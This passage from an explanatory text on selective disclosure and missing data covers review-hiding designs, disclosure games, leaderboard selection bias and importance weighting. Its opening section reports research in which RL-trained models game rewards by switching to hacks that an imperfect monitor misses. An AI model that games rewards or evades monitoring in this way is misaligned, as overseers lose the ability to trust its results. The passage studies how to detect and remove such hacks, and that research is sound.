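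### When the monitor misses some hacks

In the arithmetic puzzles, every hack required changing a file, which a simple program can detect. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tested imperfect detection by training a model with 8 billion parameters on the same kind of puzzle, with a monitor that recognised only one of three kinds of hack. Penalties eliminated that kind, but the model learned another and used it in about 26% of its answers. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. In six simpler tasks with a much smaller model, discarding failed in the same way as penalties. Hacks that the monitor could recognise almost disappeared, and the others became common.

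Partial detection also limits what an overseer can achieve by removing hacks from worked examples. In another experiment, Ward and colleagues used a dataset in which half the examples were hacks, and the monitor identified a fifth of those. With the identified hacks removed, 44% of the remaining examples were still hacks. A model trained on these examples hacked more often than models trained with most of the other methods they tried.

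Ward and colleagues propose a third option, which withholds flagged outcomes from only part of the model. They add two removable sets of parameters. Flagged rollouts update only one set, while other rollouts update both. After training, they delete the set that learned from the flagged rollouts. Hacks keep their full reward during training, so training puts little pressure on the model to replace a hack that the monitor detects with one that it misses. On the puzzles, the final model hacked in 1.6% of its answers, compared with 4.7% before this training, and its honest success rate rose by at least 16 percentage points. The method can fail if the model hacks in every rollout, because there is then no honest work to reinforce. It also often led to worse performance on the intended task than penalties did.

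An overseer can instead add penalties as new hacks appear. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* by Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), a language model regularly reads recent rollouts and writes penalties for bad behaviour that the scoring seems to reward. In clinical counselling and creative writing, this allowed longer training and gave better final results than the original scoring alone. An overseer could also audit the scores themselves. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) tests this in a task where hacks and correct answers earn the same reward.

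For reinforcement learning with group averages, these results favour penalties if the monitor is accurate and the penalty is large enough that hacking earns less reward than honest work. Discarding flagged answers is safer when the monitor often flags honest ones, and it is the natural choice for worked examples. Most of the evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and loopholes the experimenters knew about in advance.

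### Hiding reviews so that people explore

Reviews on a website are usually worth showing, but showing all of them to everyone can stop people from exploring. A visitor looking for a restaurant wants a good meal tonight and will choose the one with the best average rating. Trying another might produce useful information, but only for later visitors.

Suppose restaurant A satisfies 60% of its customers and restaurant B 50%. Each visitor sees all earlier reviews and chooses the restaurant with the higher average, counting an untried restaurant as 50% and choosing A if there is a tie. If A disappoints its first customer, its average is zero and the next visitor goes to B. If B satisfies that visitor, B's average can never fall to zero, so nobody returns to A. The chance of this is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. With a million visitors, about 100,000 fewer would then be satisfied than if everyone had chosen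 A, so showing every review reduces the number of satisfied customers by at least 20,000 on average.

Immorlica, Mao and colleagues (2018) prevent this in *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* by dividing the early visitors into *focus groups*. Each sees only the reviews by previous members of the same group. Bad luck makes some groups abandon A, but others stay with it, so both restaurants get customers. Later visitors see all the reviews. With 1,000 groups of 20 people, A receives at least 1,000 reviews and B can expect at least 400, which makes the chance of ranking them wrongly far less than 1%. Even if all 20,000 early visitors went to B, they would have only 2,000 fewer good meals on average.

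Combining the groups also removes the bias that Denrell found in people who try an option less after bad results. In the earlier example of an option that returns +1 or −1, averaging the learners' separate averages gives −0.2, while pooling all their individual results gives the true value of 0.

### Why the platform fixes the subsets in advance

The platform decides who will see whose reviews before the first visitor arrives, so a review's visibility cannot depend on its content. If the platform chose after reading them, it could show only the favourable reviews, and a careful visitor would have to infer what it had left out.

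Immorlica and colleagues add a second rule, that anyone who sees a review must also see every review its writer saw. Visitors then don't have to wonder whether hidden information influenced the choices they see. A visitor who updates by Bayes' rule will reach the same conclusion as if the earlier choices had followed a schedule set in advance.

Fixing the subsets makes it harder to adjust the amount of exploration. With one layer of focus groups, the platform explores just as much when A is clearly better as when the two options are almost equal. Over T visitors, the guaranteed limit on regret grows roughly like T^(2/3). A middle layer improves this for two options. The focus groups are divided into clusters, and each visitor in the middle layer sees the reviews from one cluster. If A is much better, every cluster shows it, and these visitors all choose A. If the two are close, B looks better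 in some clusters by luck, and the visitors who see those clusters try B again. The platform therefore gets more evidence when the options are close, even though the subsets stay fixed.

With L layers, the limit grows like T raised to the power 2^(L−1)/(2^L − 1), apart from logarithmic factors. The exponent is 2/3 for two layers and 4/7 for three, and it approaches 1/2 as L grows. For a million visitors, T raised to these three powers is 10,000, about 2,700 and 1,000. No bandit learner can guarantee an exponent below 1/2 in the worst case, even if it can order people what to choose.

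However, the group sizes in the proof are so large that the first two of the three layers alone would require more than 10²⁴ visitors. The proof shows that hiding reviews need not slow learning in the long run, but a real platform would have to use much smaller groups, for which the guarantee has not been proven. The simple design with one layer of focus groups is closer to practical use.

### What the design assumes about people

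The guarantees require that, once a visitor has seen enough reviews of an option, the visitor's estimate is within 1/(16√n) of the average of its n reviews. For 100 reviews, that is about 0.6 percentage points, or one eighth of the ordinary margin of random error. Some visitors can lean above the average and others below it. Visitors must also give an untried option an estimate of at least one third, because otherwise nobody might ever try it.

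Strong first impressions make it harder to get people to explore. In simulations with two options, Immorlica and colleagues found that the difficulty of getting people to try both rose quickly with the number of reviews they needed before giving up their initial beliefs.

The focus groups must also stay separate. If everyone can see the experiences of a few celebrities who were among the first customers, all the groups may follow them to the worse restaurant. The design still works if friends and family share some of their experiences, as long as the news doesn't travel far. If reviews arrive late, the first members of a group choose without seeing one another's results, and may all pick the restaurant that looked better at the start. By the time their reviews appear, there may be so much good evidence for that restaurant that nobody in the group tries the other.

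The platform also needs an honest review from every visitor. If satisfied customers post more often than disappointed ones, the reviews are missing not at random before the platform hides any, and fixing the subsets in advance does not help. Immorlica and colleagues leave this problem, and that of visitors with different tastes, to future work.

### Does this manipulate the visitors?

A visitor in a focus group could object that the platform hides useful reviews so that the visitor will take a risk for other people's benefit. Immorlica and colleagues defend the design by emphasising its transparency. The platform cannot favour a restaurant through its choice of reviews, and it can publish the rule that decides who sees which reviews. Each visitor gets the complete record of a smaller trial and can take it at face value. Earlier designs gave people only a recommendation, which they had to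 trust.

This answers the charge of deception well but is less convincing about consent, because the 15,000th visitor sees at most 19 reviews and can't ask for the rest. Publishing the rule doesn't let visitors opt out, since the design would stop working if they could easily find the hidden reviews elsewhere.

Focus-group members sacrifice less than it seems, though. A focus group works like an ordinary review site with very few visitors, so its members do as well as the first 20 visitors to a site that hides nothing. Even the 15,000th visitor to such a site has at least a 20% chance of arriving after the crowd has settled permanently on B. The reliable record the focus-group members would like to see exists only because the platform kept the groups apart. A platform that still considers this unfair could show everyone all the reviews and pay some visitors to try the less popular restaurant,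 an approach other researchers have studied.

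## Can a learner see through withholding by treating silence as evidence?

A learner who knows what a reporter wants can sometimes work out what it is hiding. The doctor in the first section saw 300 successes and 400 failures of treatment A, with 300 results missing, so worst-case bounds put A's success rate between 30% and 60%. But suppose the doctor also knows that the reporter has every result and wants A to look bad. Such a reporter would have shown every failure, so the missing results must all be successes. The doctor can then work out that the true rate is 60%, and the reporter gains nothing by hiding the successes.

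### How silence can reveal everything

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) turned this reasoning into a general argument. Suppose a seller knows a product's quality, which is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The seller can prove the quality for free or stay silent, but cannot lie. Buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth.

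If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, 3. A seller with quality 5 would do better to report it. Buyers would then know that a silent seller has quality of at most 4 and would pay only 2.5, so a seller with quality 4 would report as well, and so on for lower qualities.

| Qualities still silent | What buyers pay for silence | Who gains most by reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3.0 | Quality 5 |
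| 1 to 4 | 2.5 | Quality 4 |
| 1 to 3 | 2.0 | Quality 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | Quality 2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | Nobody |

In the end only the worst sellers stay silent, and buyers know it. Economists call this *unravelling*. It happens without anyone forcing sellers to report, but only if buyers know that the seller has the evidence, can show it for free and wants a high price. Buyers must also draw the right conclusion from silence.

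### When the reporter may have nothing to report

Dye (1985) showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* that unravelling stops early if some reporters have no evidence and cannot prove that they have none. A reporter with a bad result can then stay silent and be mistaken for one of them.

Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a share p of sellers have no evidence. Let t be the price that buyers pay for a silent seller's product. A seller with evidence stays silent if the quality is below t. The silent sellers therefore consist of a share p with an average quality of 1/2 and a share (1 − p)t with an average quality of t/2. If buyers are right on average,

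t = [p × 1/2 + (1 − p)t × t/2]/[p + (1 − p)t],

and solving for t gives

t = √p/(1 + √p).

| Sellers without evidence | Price of silence, t | Silent sellers who are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 90% |
| 10% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |

Even if only one seller in a hundred has no evidence, the worst 9% of those who do have it can stay silent. Buyers who know the share of sellers without evidence (p) are not misled on average, but they can't tell which silent sellers are hiding evidence. At p = 25%, they pay 0.33 for every silent product. This underpays sellers without evidence, whose products are worth 0.5 on average, and overpays those hiding it, whose products are worth 0.17 on average.

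Buyers who are wrong about p, the share of sellers with no evidence, systematically misprice products whose sellers stay silent. If p is 25% but buyers believe it is 1%, they pay 0.09 for silent sellers' products worth 0.40 on average. If p is 10% but buyers believe it is 50%, they pay 0.41 for products worth 0.27. A learner can therefore be too suspicious or too trusting, and may not be able to tell which from the visible reports.

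A cost of reporting has a similar effect. If every seller has evidence but must pay c to show it, a seller at the threshold t is indifferent when t − c = t/2, so t = 2c. With a cost of 0.05, the worst tenth of sellers stay silent. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) treats all such obstacles as a cost, or sometimes a benefit, that only the reporter knows and that may depend on the result. It shows that uncertainty about this cost can lead reporters to disclose bad news systematically. Suppose regulators press firms with bad results to report, and 80% of them do, while only 20% of firms with good results report. If the two kinds are equally common, 80% of silent firms have good results, so a buyer who takes silence as a sign of bad results will usually be wrong.

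The reporter may also hold several pieces of evidence, without the learner knowing how many. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) constructs equilibria of a simple one-off game in which the reporter sometimes discloses pieces other than the most favourable one.

### Do people read silence sceptically?

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the theory in a simple laboratory game between a sender and a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and senders who expected a milder response to silence withheld more.

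The seller example shows why sellers can gain by withholding in such a population. If half of the buyers ignore the silence and pay 3 for a silent product, and the other half pay 1, a silent seller gets 2 on average. A seller whose product has quality 1 now gains by staying silent, and one whose product has quality 2 loses nothing. The sceptical buyers therefore also misjudge some products, paying 1 for products that are worth 2.

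Receivers can correct the mistake if they learn the hidden value after each guess, because they soon notice that silence usually means a low value. Many of the learners in earlier sections, such as the bank with its rejected applicants, never get this feedback, so experience alone will not teach them what the gaps in their records mean.

People also make this mistake when nobody is trying to deceive them. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke studied news sources that decide whether to share information by how well it fits what their audience already believes. A substantial fraction of participants treated the average of the information they saw as the average of all the information. Suppose ten analysts forecast inflation, and a newspaper whose readers expect it to rise prints only the four forecasts that agree. A sceptical reader who knows the newspaper's habit will infer that the other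 six disagree, but a reader who makes this mistake will conclude that analysts agree inflation will rise.

In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) found strong evidence of such *selection neglect* in a game where people learned about investments from other people's results. The bias was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated. Suppose half of all projects would succeed, but investors see only the results of projects that someone funded. If others fund projects at random, half of the visible ones succeed. If others can spot good projects, perhaps 80% of the visible ones succeed, and an observer who takes this as the success rate of all projects will invest too readily. The bias was milder when people's information was more closely correlated. This makes sense because an observer who likes the same projects as everyone else will mostly consider projects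 that resemble the visible ones.

### Do language models?

The seller game would be an easy test for language models because the correct response to silence is known, but published results on it are hard to find. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested a related skill with transcripts of trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A language model played the court and received the evidence in three rounds, with either the most or the least incriminating items first.

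The models came fairly close to Bayes' rule without any instructions on how to update their beliefs. Stronger evidence changed their beliefs more, and the order of the evidence had a limited effect. In trials where the items of evidence were roughly independent, the larger models' stated beliefs correlated moderately with beliefs calculated by Bayes' rule, while smaller models did worse. But every court eventually saw all the evidence, so a model could do well without accounting for what the prosecution had left out.

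### Learning from a trainer's silence

Silence can also be informative when the reporter wants to help. People who train a program by praising and punishing its actions often don't respond to an action, and a program that treats feedback as a numerical reward will usually count this silence as zero. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Behaviors via Human-Delivered Discrete Feedback*, observed that some trainers mostly praise correct actions and let mistakes pass, while others mostly punish mistakes. Their algorithm SABL therefore includes separate probabilities that the trainer stays silent after a correct action and after a mistake.

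Suppose a trainer praises 90% of correct actions and punishes 20% of mistakes. Silence then follows 10% of correct actions and 80% of mistakes, so it is eight times as likely after a mistake. If the learner thought an action was equally likely to be right or wrong, silence raises the probability of a mistake from 50% to about 89%. In online studies with human trainers, Loftin and colleagues' algorithms needed less feedback to learn than algorithms that treated feedback as a numerical reward.

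The same calculation misleads a learner that has the wrong model of the trainer. Suppose the trainer actually punishes 90% of mistakes and praises only 20% of correct actions. After silence, the action is now right with the same 89% probability, but the learner concludes that it was probably wrong. After two silences in a row, the learner puts the odds at 64 to 1 that the action is wrong, when they are 64 to 1 that it is right. Explicit praise or punishment can still correct the error, but this trainer rarely gives praise.

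Loftin and colleagues' second algorithm, I-SABL, reduces this risk by inferring the trainer's strategy along with the task. If the trainer has praised an action several times but stayed silent other times the learner took it, silence cannot be a reliable sign of a mistake. The learner needs some explicit feedback to make this inference.

A trainer's inattention makes silence weaker evidence of a mistake, just as sellers with nothing to disclose make silence weaker evidence of bad news in Dye's model. If the first trainer looks away half the time, silence follows 55% of correct actions and 90% of mistakes. Silence is therefore only 1.6 times as likely after a mistake as after a correct action, and it raises the learner's probability that the action was wrong from 50% to only 62%.

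A reporter who wants silence to be informative can achieve this by reporting good news more reliably. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (2025) gives a formula for a forecaster whose peer has separate information. The peer's information agrees with a correct forecast with probability q and with a wrong one with probability 1 − q. The peer never reports a disagreement and reports an agreement with probability α. Silence then multiplies the odds that the forecast is correct by

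(1 − qα)/(1 − (1 − q)α).

For q = 0.8, this factor is 1 when the peer never reports, 0.67 when the peer reports half of all agreements, and 0.25 when the peer reports all of them. Suppose forecasters will act on new, conflicting information only if silence at least halves the odds in favour of their original forecast. The peer then has to report about 71% of agreements for them to act. Reporting more than that doesn't change how forecasters respond to silence. An overseer that is reluctant to criticise can therefore still teach a learner to recognise mistakes, if it praises good work consistently and the learner knows it does.

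### Leaderboards that show only the best score

Public rankings of language models are a good test of sceptical reading, because many developers and customers use them and the companies being ranked have an obvious interest in high scores. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, a company can test unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names, see their scores, and decide which version to release. The other versions' scores never appear on the public leaderboard.

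Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated how often companies did this. From January to March 2025, they collected about 5,900 pairs of answers from the site and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They identified 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. On a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images, they found 16 more from Meta. The counts are approximate, because a model's answer about its own origin can be wrong. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

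The published score is the highest of several uncertain ones, so it tends to be too high. Singh and colleagues calculate that a score based on n votes has a standard error of about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. The highest of N independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 0.56 standard deviations above the mean for N = 2, 1.54 for N = 10, 2.00 for N = 27 and 2.25 for N = 50. If all the variants are equally good, multiplying these figures by 6.3 gives the expected gain, in points, from choosing the highest score.

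In practice, the variants differ in quality. If the standard deviation of their true scores is 20 points, that of their measured scores is √(20² + 6.3²), or about 21. The gain is then much larger, but most of it is real, because the variant with the highest measured score is usually one of the better ones.

| Variants tested | Gain if all are equally good | Gain if true scores vary | Part of the second gain due to luck |
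|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 12 points | 1 point |
| 10 | 10 points | 32 points | 3 points |
| 27 | 13 points | 42 points | 4 points |
| 50 | 14 points | 47 points | 4 points |

Singh and colleagues estimate somewhat higher values for 50 variants, about 18 and 56 points, because they use √(2 ln N), an upper limit on the average maximum.

Their best-known figure, a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, comes from a simulation that drew true scores from a normal distribution with a mean of 1,200 and kept the highest. A gain of that size requires a standard deviation of about 65 points. An appendix gives a gain of 50 points from 20 variants, which implies a standard deviation of about 27. The result depends almost entirely on how much the variants differ, and they assumed that spread instead of measuring it.

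Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A company that published only the higher score would have gained several places in both cases, even though the two models in the first case were identical.

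### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the variance in the simulation was arbitrary. It puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table for equally good variants. It also notes that the identical copies had margins of error of ±27 and about ±20 points, so their scores were statistically indistinguishable.

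That is true, but choosing the higher score turns such random differences into an advantage. If those margins are 95% intervals, publishing the better of the two scores would add about 7 points on average. The live experiment therefore shows that the mechanism works, though two pairs of scores are too few to show how much companies gained from it.

LMArena also argued that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is useful. The table mostly supports this. When true scores vary by 20 points, a company that tests 27 variants publishes a score only about 4 points too high for the model it releases. Its rivals have more reason to complain, since a company that can test only one variant misses most of a 42-point gain. Singh and colleagues say that only some companies knew they could test many variants. LMArena says that it published its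 policy in March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for.

Even a variant that really does better on Chatbot Arena may not be better elsewhere. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of data from the site. On a test built from Chatbot Arena questions, the model's answers beat a rival model's 23.5% of the time when it was trained without this data, and 49.9% of the time when the data made up 70% of its training set. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. LMArena replied that the Chatbot Arena test has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so it does not show how human voters would respond. But in April 2025 LMArena itself said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025).

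### Can readers correct the scores themselves?

A sceptical reader who knew how many variants a company had tested could subtract the expected luck from its published score. If the variants were equally good, the correction would be zero for a company that had tested one and 13 points for a company that had tested 27. But the leaderboard doesn't show how many variants each company tested. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models, and that total doesn't show how many variants were tested to produce any one score.

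A company's silence about how many variants it tested is informative only if readers can check the numbers that other companies announce. In theory, if readers could check, a company that had tested only one variant would say so, then one that had tested two, until readers assumed the worst about any company that stayed silent. But a company can prove only that it tested a variant, by publishing the score. It can't prove on its own that it tested no others, because only the operators have the full list.

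The operators have since changed some of their rules. They first promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, they would mark the released model's score as provisional until it had received 2,000 new votes after release. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, they introduced a broader rule on September 18, 2025. Any model tested anonymously before its release now has a "preliminary" tag until it has enough new votes.

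New votes reduce the bias because the luck that helped a variant win does not carry over to them. If the old votes still count, the bias shrinks only as fast as their share of the total. With 3,000 votes before release and 2,000 afterwards, three-fifths of the bias remains, so an initial 13 points would still be about 8. Bringing it down to about 1 point would take 27,000 new votes. Counting only the new votes would remove the bias at once, but the margin of error would be wider at first.

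Singh and colleagues' main recommendation was to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, but Arena has not adopted it. Under its policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, companies can still test several variants. Arena sends them the results privately and then removes the variants from the site. Companies cannot stop a test of a model that is already public, and a company that gives the public early access to a model on the site must confirm in writing that it will release the same one. The preliminary tag shows readers that a company tested a model before releasing it, but not how many other variants it tested.

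## When does importance weighting repair the damage?

A learner that knows how likely each outcome was to be shown can often correct for the selection by giving more weight to the reports that were less likely to be shown. In the first section's example, the reporter shows every failure of treatment A but only half of its successes, so the doctor sees 300 successes and 400 failures. Each reported success stands for two real ones, so the doctor can count it twice. This gives 600 successes and 400 failures, which matches the true success rate of 60%.

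### Why the weighted average is unbiased

Importance weighting divides each visible outcome by its revelation probability, π. For n cases, the estimated average is

(1/n) × Σ RY/π,

where R is 1 for a visible outcome and 0 for a hidden one. A case with outcome Y contributes Y/π with probability π, and nothing otherwise, so its expected contribution is π × Y/π = Y. Every case therefore contributes its true outcome on average, and the expected value of the estimate is the true average. The proof requires that the probabilities be correct and that none of them be zero. It does not require π to be unrelated to Y.

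The table shows the formula applied to treatment A, first with the true probabilities and then with 0.7, the overall share of results that the doctor sees.

| Probabilities used | Weight of a success | Weight of a failure | Weighted successes | Weighted failures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for successes, 1 for failures | 2 | 1 | 600 | 400 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 for every result | 1.43 | 1.43 | 429 | 571 | 0.43 |

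The second row matches the naive average because its weights are equal. The first row is correct even though A's results are missing not at random, because the doctor needs probabilities only for the visible results and can see which of those are successes. The usual obstacle is that the learner doesn't know the probabilities, and then it needs other assumptions or extra variables.

### The price in random error

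If the reporter decides about each case independently, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × (Var(Y) + E[Y²(1 − π)/π]).

The first term is ordinary sampling error. The second comes from the hidden results, and it grows without limit as π approaches zero. For treatment A the two terms are 0.24 and 0.6, so the variance is 3.5 times what it would be with every result visible, and 1,000 patients give about the same precision as 286 fully reported ones. If the reporter showed only 1% of A's successes, the doctor would see about six, each weighted to count as 100, and the standard error would be 0.24.

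*Self-normalised* weighting divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. If too many successes happen to be visible, the numerator and denominator both rise, which cancels part of the error. For treatment A, this lowers the variance from 0.84/n to about 0.34/n but adds a small bias that disappears as n grows. The method also works without n, so a doctor who knows the reporter's rule but not that 300 results are missing can still calculate 600/(600 + 400).

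*Clipping* puts an upper limit on the weights. Suppose a treatment cures 60% of all patients, and 90% of patients report their outcome with probability 0.5 while the rest report with probability 0.01. With 1,000 patients, only about one report comes from the second group, and the standard error is 0.082. Clipping the weights at 10 makes the estimate too low by 0.054 on average but cuts the standard error to 0.029, for a typical total error of 0.061. With 100,000 patients, the unclipped estimate has a standard error of only 0.008, while the clipped estimate is still too low by 0.054 on average. Clipping therefore reduces error in small samples but increases it in large ones unless the limit rises with the sample size.

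### The doubly robust estimator

A learner may also have a model that predicts outcomes from visible features. Let g be the prediction for a case and π̂ its assumed revelation probability. The *doubly robust* estimator is the average of

g + (R/π̂) × (Y − g).

The doubly robust estimator starts from a model's predictions for every case and uses the visible outcomes to correct them. The importance weights multiply only the prediction errors, which are smaller than the outcomes if the model is good, so the estimate usually varies less than with importance weighting alone.

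Its expected error is the average of (π/π̂ − 1) × (Y − g). The table applies the estimator to the first section's example of younger and older patients, whose overall cure rate was 60%.

| Assumed revelation probability | Predicted cure rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: 0.5 for younger, 1 for older | Wrong: 0.5 for everyone | 0.60 |
| Wrong: 0.75 for everyone | Correct: 0.8 for younger, 0.4 for older | 0.60 |
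| Wrong: 0.75 for everyone | Wrong: 0.5 for everyone | 0.53 |

One correct model is enough to make the product average zero. If the probabilities are right, the first factor is zero for every patient. If the predictions are right, the second factor averages zero within each age group, and so does the product, because the first factor is the same for everyone in a group.

The second half of this argument fails when visibility depends on the outcome, because the first factor differs between successes and failures. Suppose the doctor's model correctly predicts a 60% success rate for treatment A, but the doctor assumes that π is 0.7 throughout. The "correction" then lowers the estimate from 0.60 to 0.43. When outcomes are missing not at random, a good prediction model can reduce the variance, but it can't correct the bias from wrong probabilities.

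### When the weights are wrong

Importance weighting cannot correct for results that had no chance of being reported. If the reporter never shows results from a fifth of the patients, the self-normalised average describes only the other four-fifths. A learner that knows 1,000 people received the treatment can detect the gap, because the weights will add up to only about 800. It must then use worst-case bounds for the missing fifth, which leave an interval 0.2 wide.

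The same check doesn't detect probabilities that are wrong but positive. Learners often estimate π by using visible features, such as age, to predict whether a result will appear. If A's success rate is the same at every age, the prediction is 0.7 for everyone. The weights of the 700 visible results then add up to exactly 1,000, but the estimate is still 0.43. Weights based on visible features correct for groups that report less often than others, but they don't change the naive average within each group.

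A reporter can also change its rule after the learner has discovered it. Suppose it now shows two-thirds of A's successes and half of its failures, or 400 successes and 200 failures. A doctor who still weights successes by 2 and failures by 1 gets 800 successes and 200 failures, a rate of 80%. This is further from the true rate of 60% than the naive average of 67%. The doctor can't detect the change from the data, because a treatment that really succeeded 80% of the time would produce the same 600 reports under the old rule. Weighting is therefore safest when someone other than the reporter sets the reporting probabilities, such as an auditor who picks cases at random.

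### Ratings of things people chose for themselves

People mostly watch films they expect to like, and rate only some of those. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) applied importance weighting to this problem in *Recommendations as Treatments*. They treated each user-item pair as having some probability that its rating is visible, and weighted a recommender system's errors by the inverse of that probability in both training and testing.

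One experiment used a table of film ratings that had been filled in artificially so that every true rating was available, then revealed 5% of it, mostly high ratings. It compared two sets of predictions that were correct except that some films were wrongly given five stars. The true rating of those films was one star in the first set and four stars in the second.

| | True average error | Naive estimate | Weighted estimate |
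|---|---|---|---|
| One-star films predicted as five | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Four-star films predicted as five | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The naive estimate ranks the two sets in the wrong order because one-star ratings were rarely visible. The weighted estimate matches the truth, but here the experimenters had set the probabilities themselves.

With real ratings they had to estimate them. For a set of songs from Yahoo, they used Bayes' rule:

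P(visible | rating r) = P(rating r | visible) × P(visible)/P(rating r).

Suppose users rate 2% of all songs, and five-star ratings make up 40% of the visible ratings but would make up only 10% if people rated songs at random. A five-star rating is then visible with probability 0.4 × 0.02/0.1, or 8%. The 10% figure has to come from people who rate songs they did not choose. Yahoo had asked 5,400 users to rate ten random songs each, and Schnabel and colleagues used 5% of these ratings to estimate the probabilities. On the remaining ratings, weighting cut the mean squared error from 1.891 to 0.989.

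In a second test, 290 people shopped for coats in a simulated online store. The researchers estimated the probabilities from features of the shoppers and the coats, without any random ratings, and the error fell only from 1.202 to 1.093. The two datasets differ in many ways, which limits the comparison, but the result is consistent with the lesson of treatment A. With about 2,700 random ratings in the first test, the researchers could estimate how visibility depends on the rating itself, which they could not do from features alone.

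Later research has extended the method to doubly robust training and, in *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback* (2024), to ratings that are unreliable as well as selectively visible. The benefit of these refinements is less certain than their published scores suggest. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Debias Can be Unreliable* that the usual evaluations of such systems can be biased too. A test on ten random songs per person can measure how accurately a system predicts ratings, but a recommender has to find the best song among thousands, which is much harder than picking the best of ten.

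### Purchases that have not happened yet

Advertising systems face a similar problem with late outcomes. They predict how likely a click is to lead to a *conversion*, the action the advertiser wants, usually a purchase. The delay between click and conversion can be anything from milliseconds to months, according to *Display advertising* (2017). A click that has not yet led to a conversion looks the same as one that never will, so a system that records it as a failure creates a *false negative* if the conversion comes later.

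Suppose 20% of clicks lead to a purchase, half of them on the first day. A system has 1,000 clicks from last month, with 200 purchases, and 1,000 from yesterday, with 100 so far. If it counts the other 900 recent clicks as failures, the purchase rate appears to be 300/2,000, or 15%. If it leaves those 900 out because they are undecided but keeps the 100 recent buyers, the rate appears to be 300/1,100, or 27%. *MTL-MHOL* (Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) found the second error in data from the advertising company Criteo. The true rate was about 4.9%, and an ordinary neural network's average prediction was off by 3.4 percentage points.

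The system could avoid both errors by using only clicks old enough to have a final outcome, but its information would be out of date. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Personalized Interpolation* that a model that waits seven days for complete data may already be obsolete. Ktena, Tejani and colleagues (2019) say in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* that even a five-minute delay in updating could do a lot of damage at Twitter.

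Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, proposed a way to use recent clicks without deciding too early. The method trains two models together. One estimates p, the probability that a click will ever lead to a purchase, and the other estimates λ, the speed at which purchases arrive. It assumes that delays follow an exponential distribution, so that a purchase that is going to happen is still missing after e days with probability exp(−λe). The probability of seeing no purchase by then is

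1 − p + p × exp(−λe).

The first part, 1 − p, covers people who will never buy, and the second covers those who will buy later. Training fits the values of p and λ that make the observed record of purchases and non-purchases most probable. If p is 20% and the average delay is five days, a click that has not led to a purchase after one day still has a 17% chance of doing so. That chance falls to 8% after five days and 1% after fifteen. The model therefore learns little from a recent click without a purchase and treats an old one almost as a failure.

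### Weights for late purchases

Chapelle's method must track the age of each click. Ktena and colleagues looked for methods that suit a system that learns continuously and doesn't store its data. One of these enters every example as a failure at once, enters it again as a success if the desired action follows, and uses importance weights to remove the resulting bias. They studied clicks on video advertisements, and in live tests revenue per thousand requests was 55% higher than with the uncorrected method.

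Later systems wait for a short time, called the observation window, before they enter a click. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*, derive the weights for this version, known as ES-DFM. Let s be the share of purchases that come after the window. Each click then produces 1 + ps records on average, because a late purchase adds a second one. The weight of each record is its true probability divided by its frequency in this inflated stream:

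success: 1 + ps

failure: (1 − p)(1 + ps)/(1 − p + ps).

With 1,000 clicks, p = 0.2 and s = 0.5, the system enters 100 successes and 900 failures when the window closes, and 100 of those failures are false. The other 100 purchases arrive later as additional successes. The stream now holds 200 successes and 900 failures, so the apparent rate is 18%. Weighting the successes by 1.1 and the failures by 0.978 changes the counts to 220 and 880, which brings the rate to 20%.

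The formula needs p, which the system is still learning. In practice, the system uses its current estimate of p and takes s from a separate model trained on older records. Unlike the probabilities in the proof at the start of this section, both are estimates, so the result is only as accurate as they are.

### What the newer methods add

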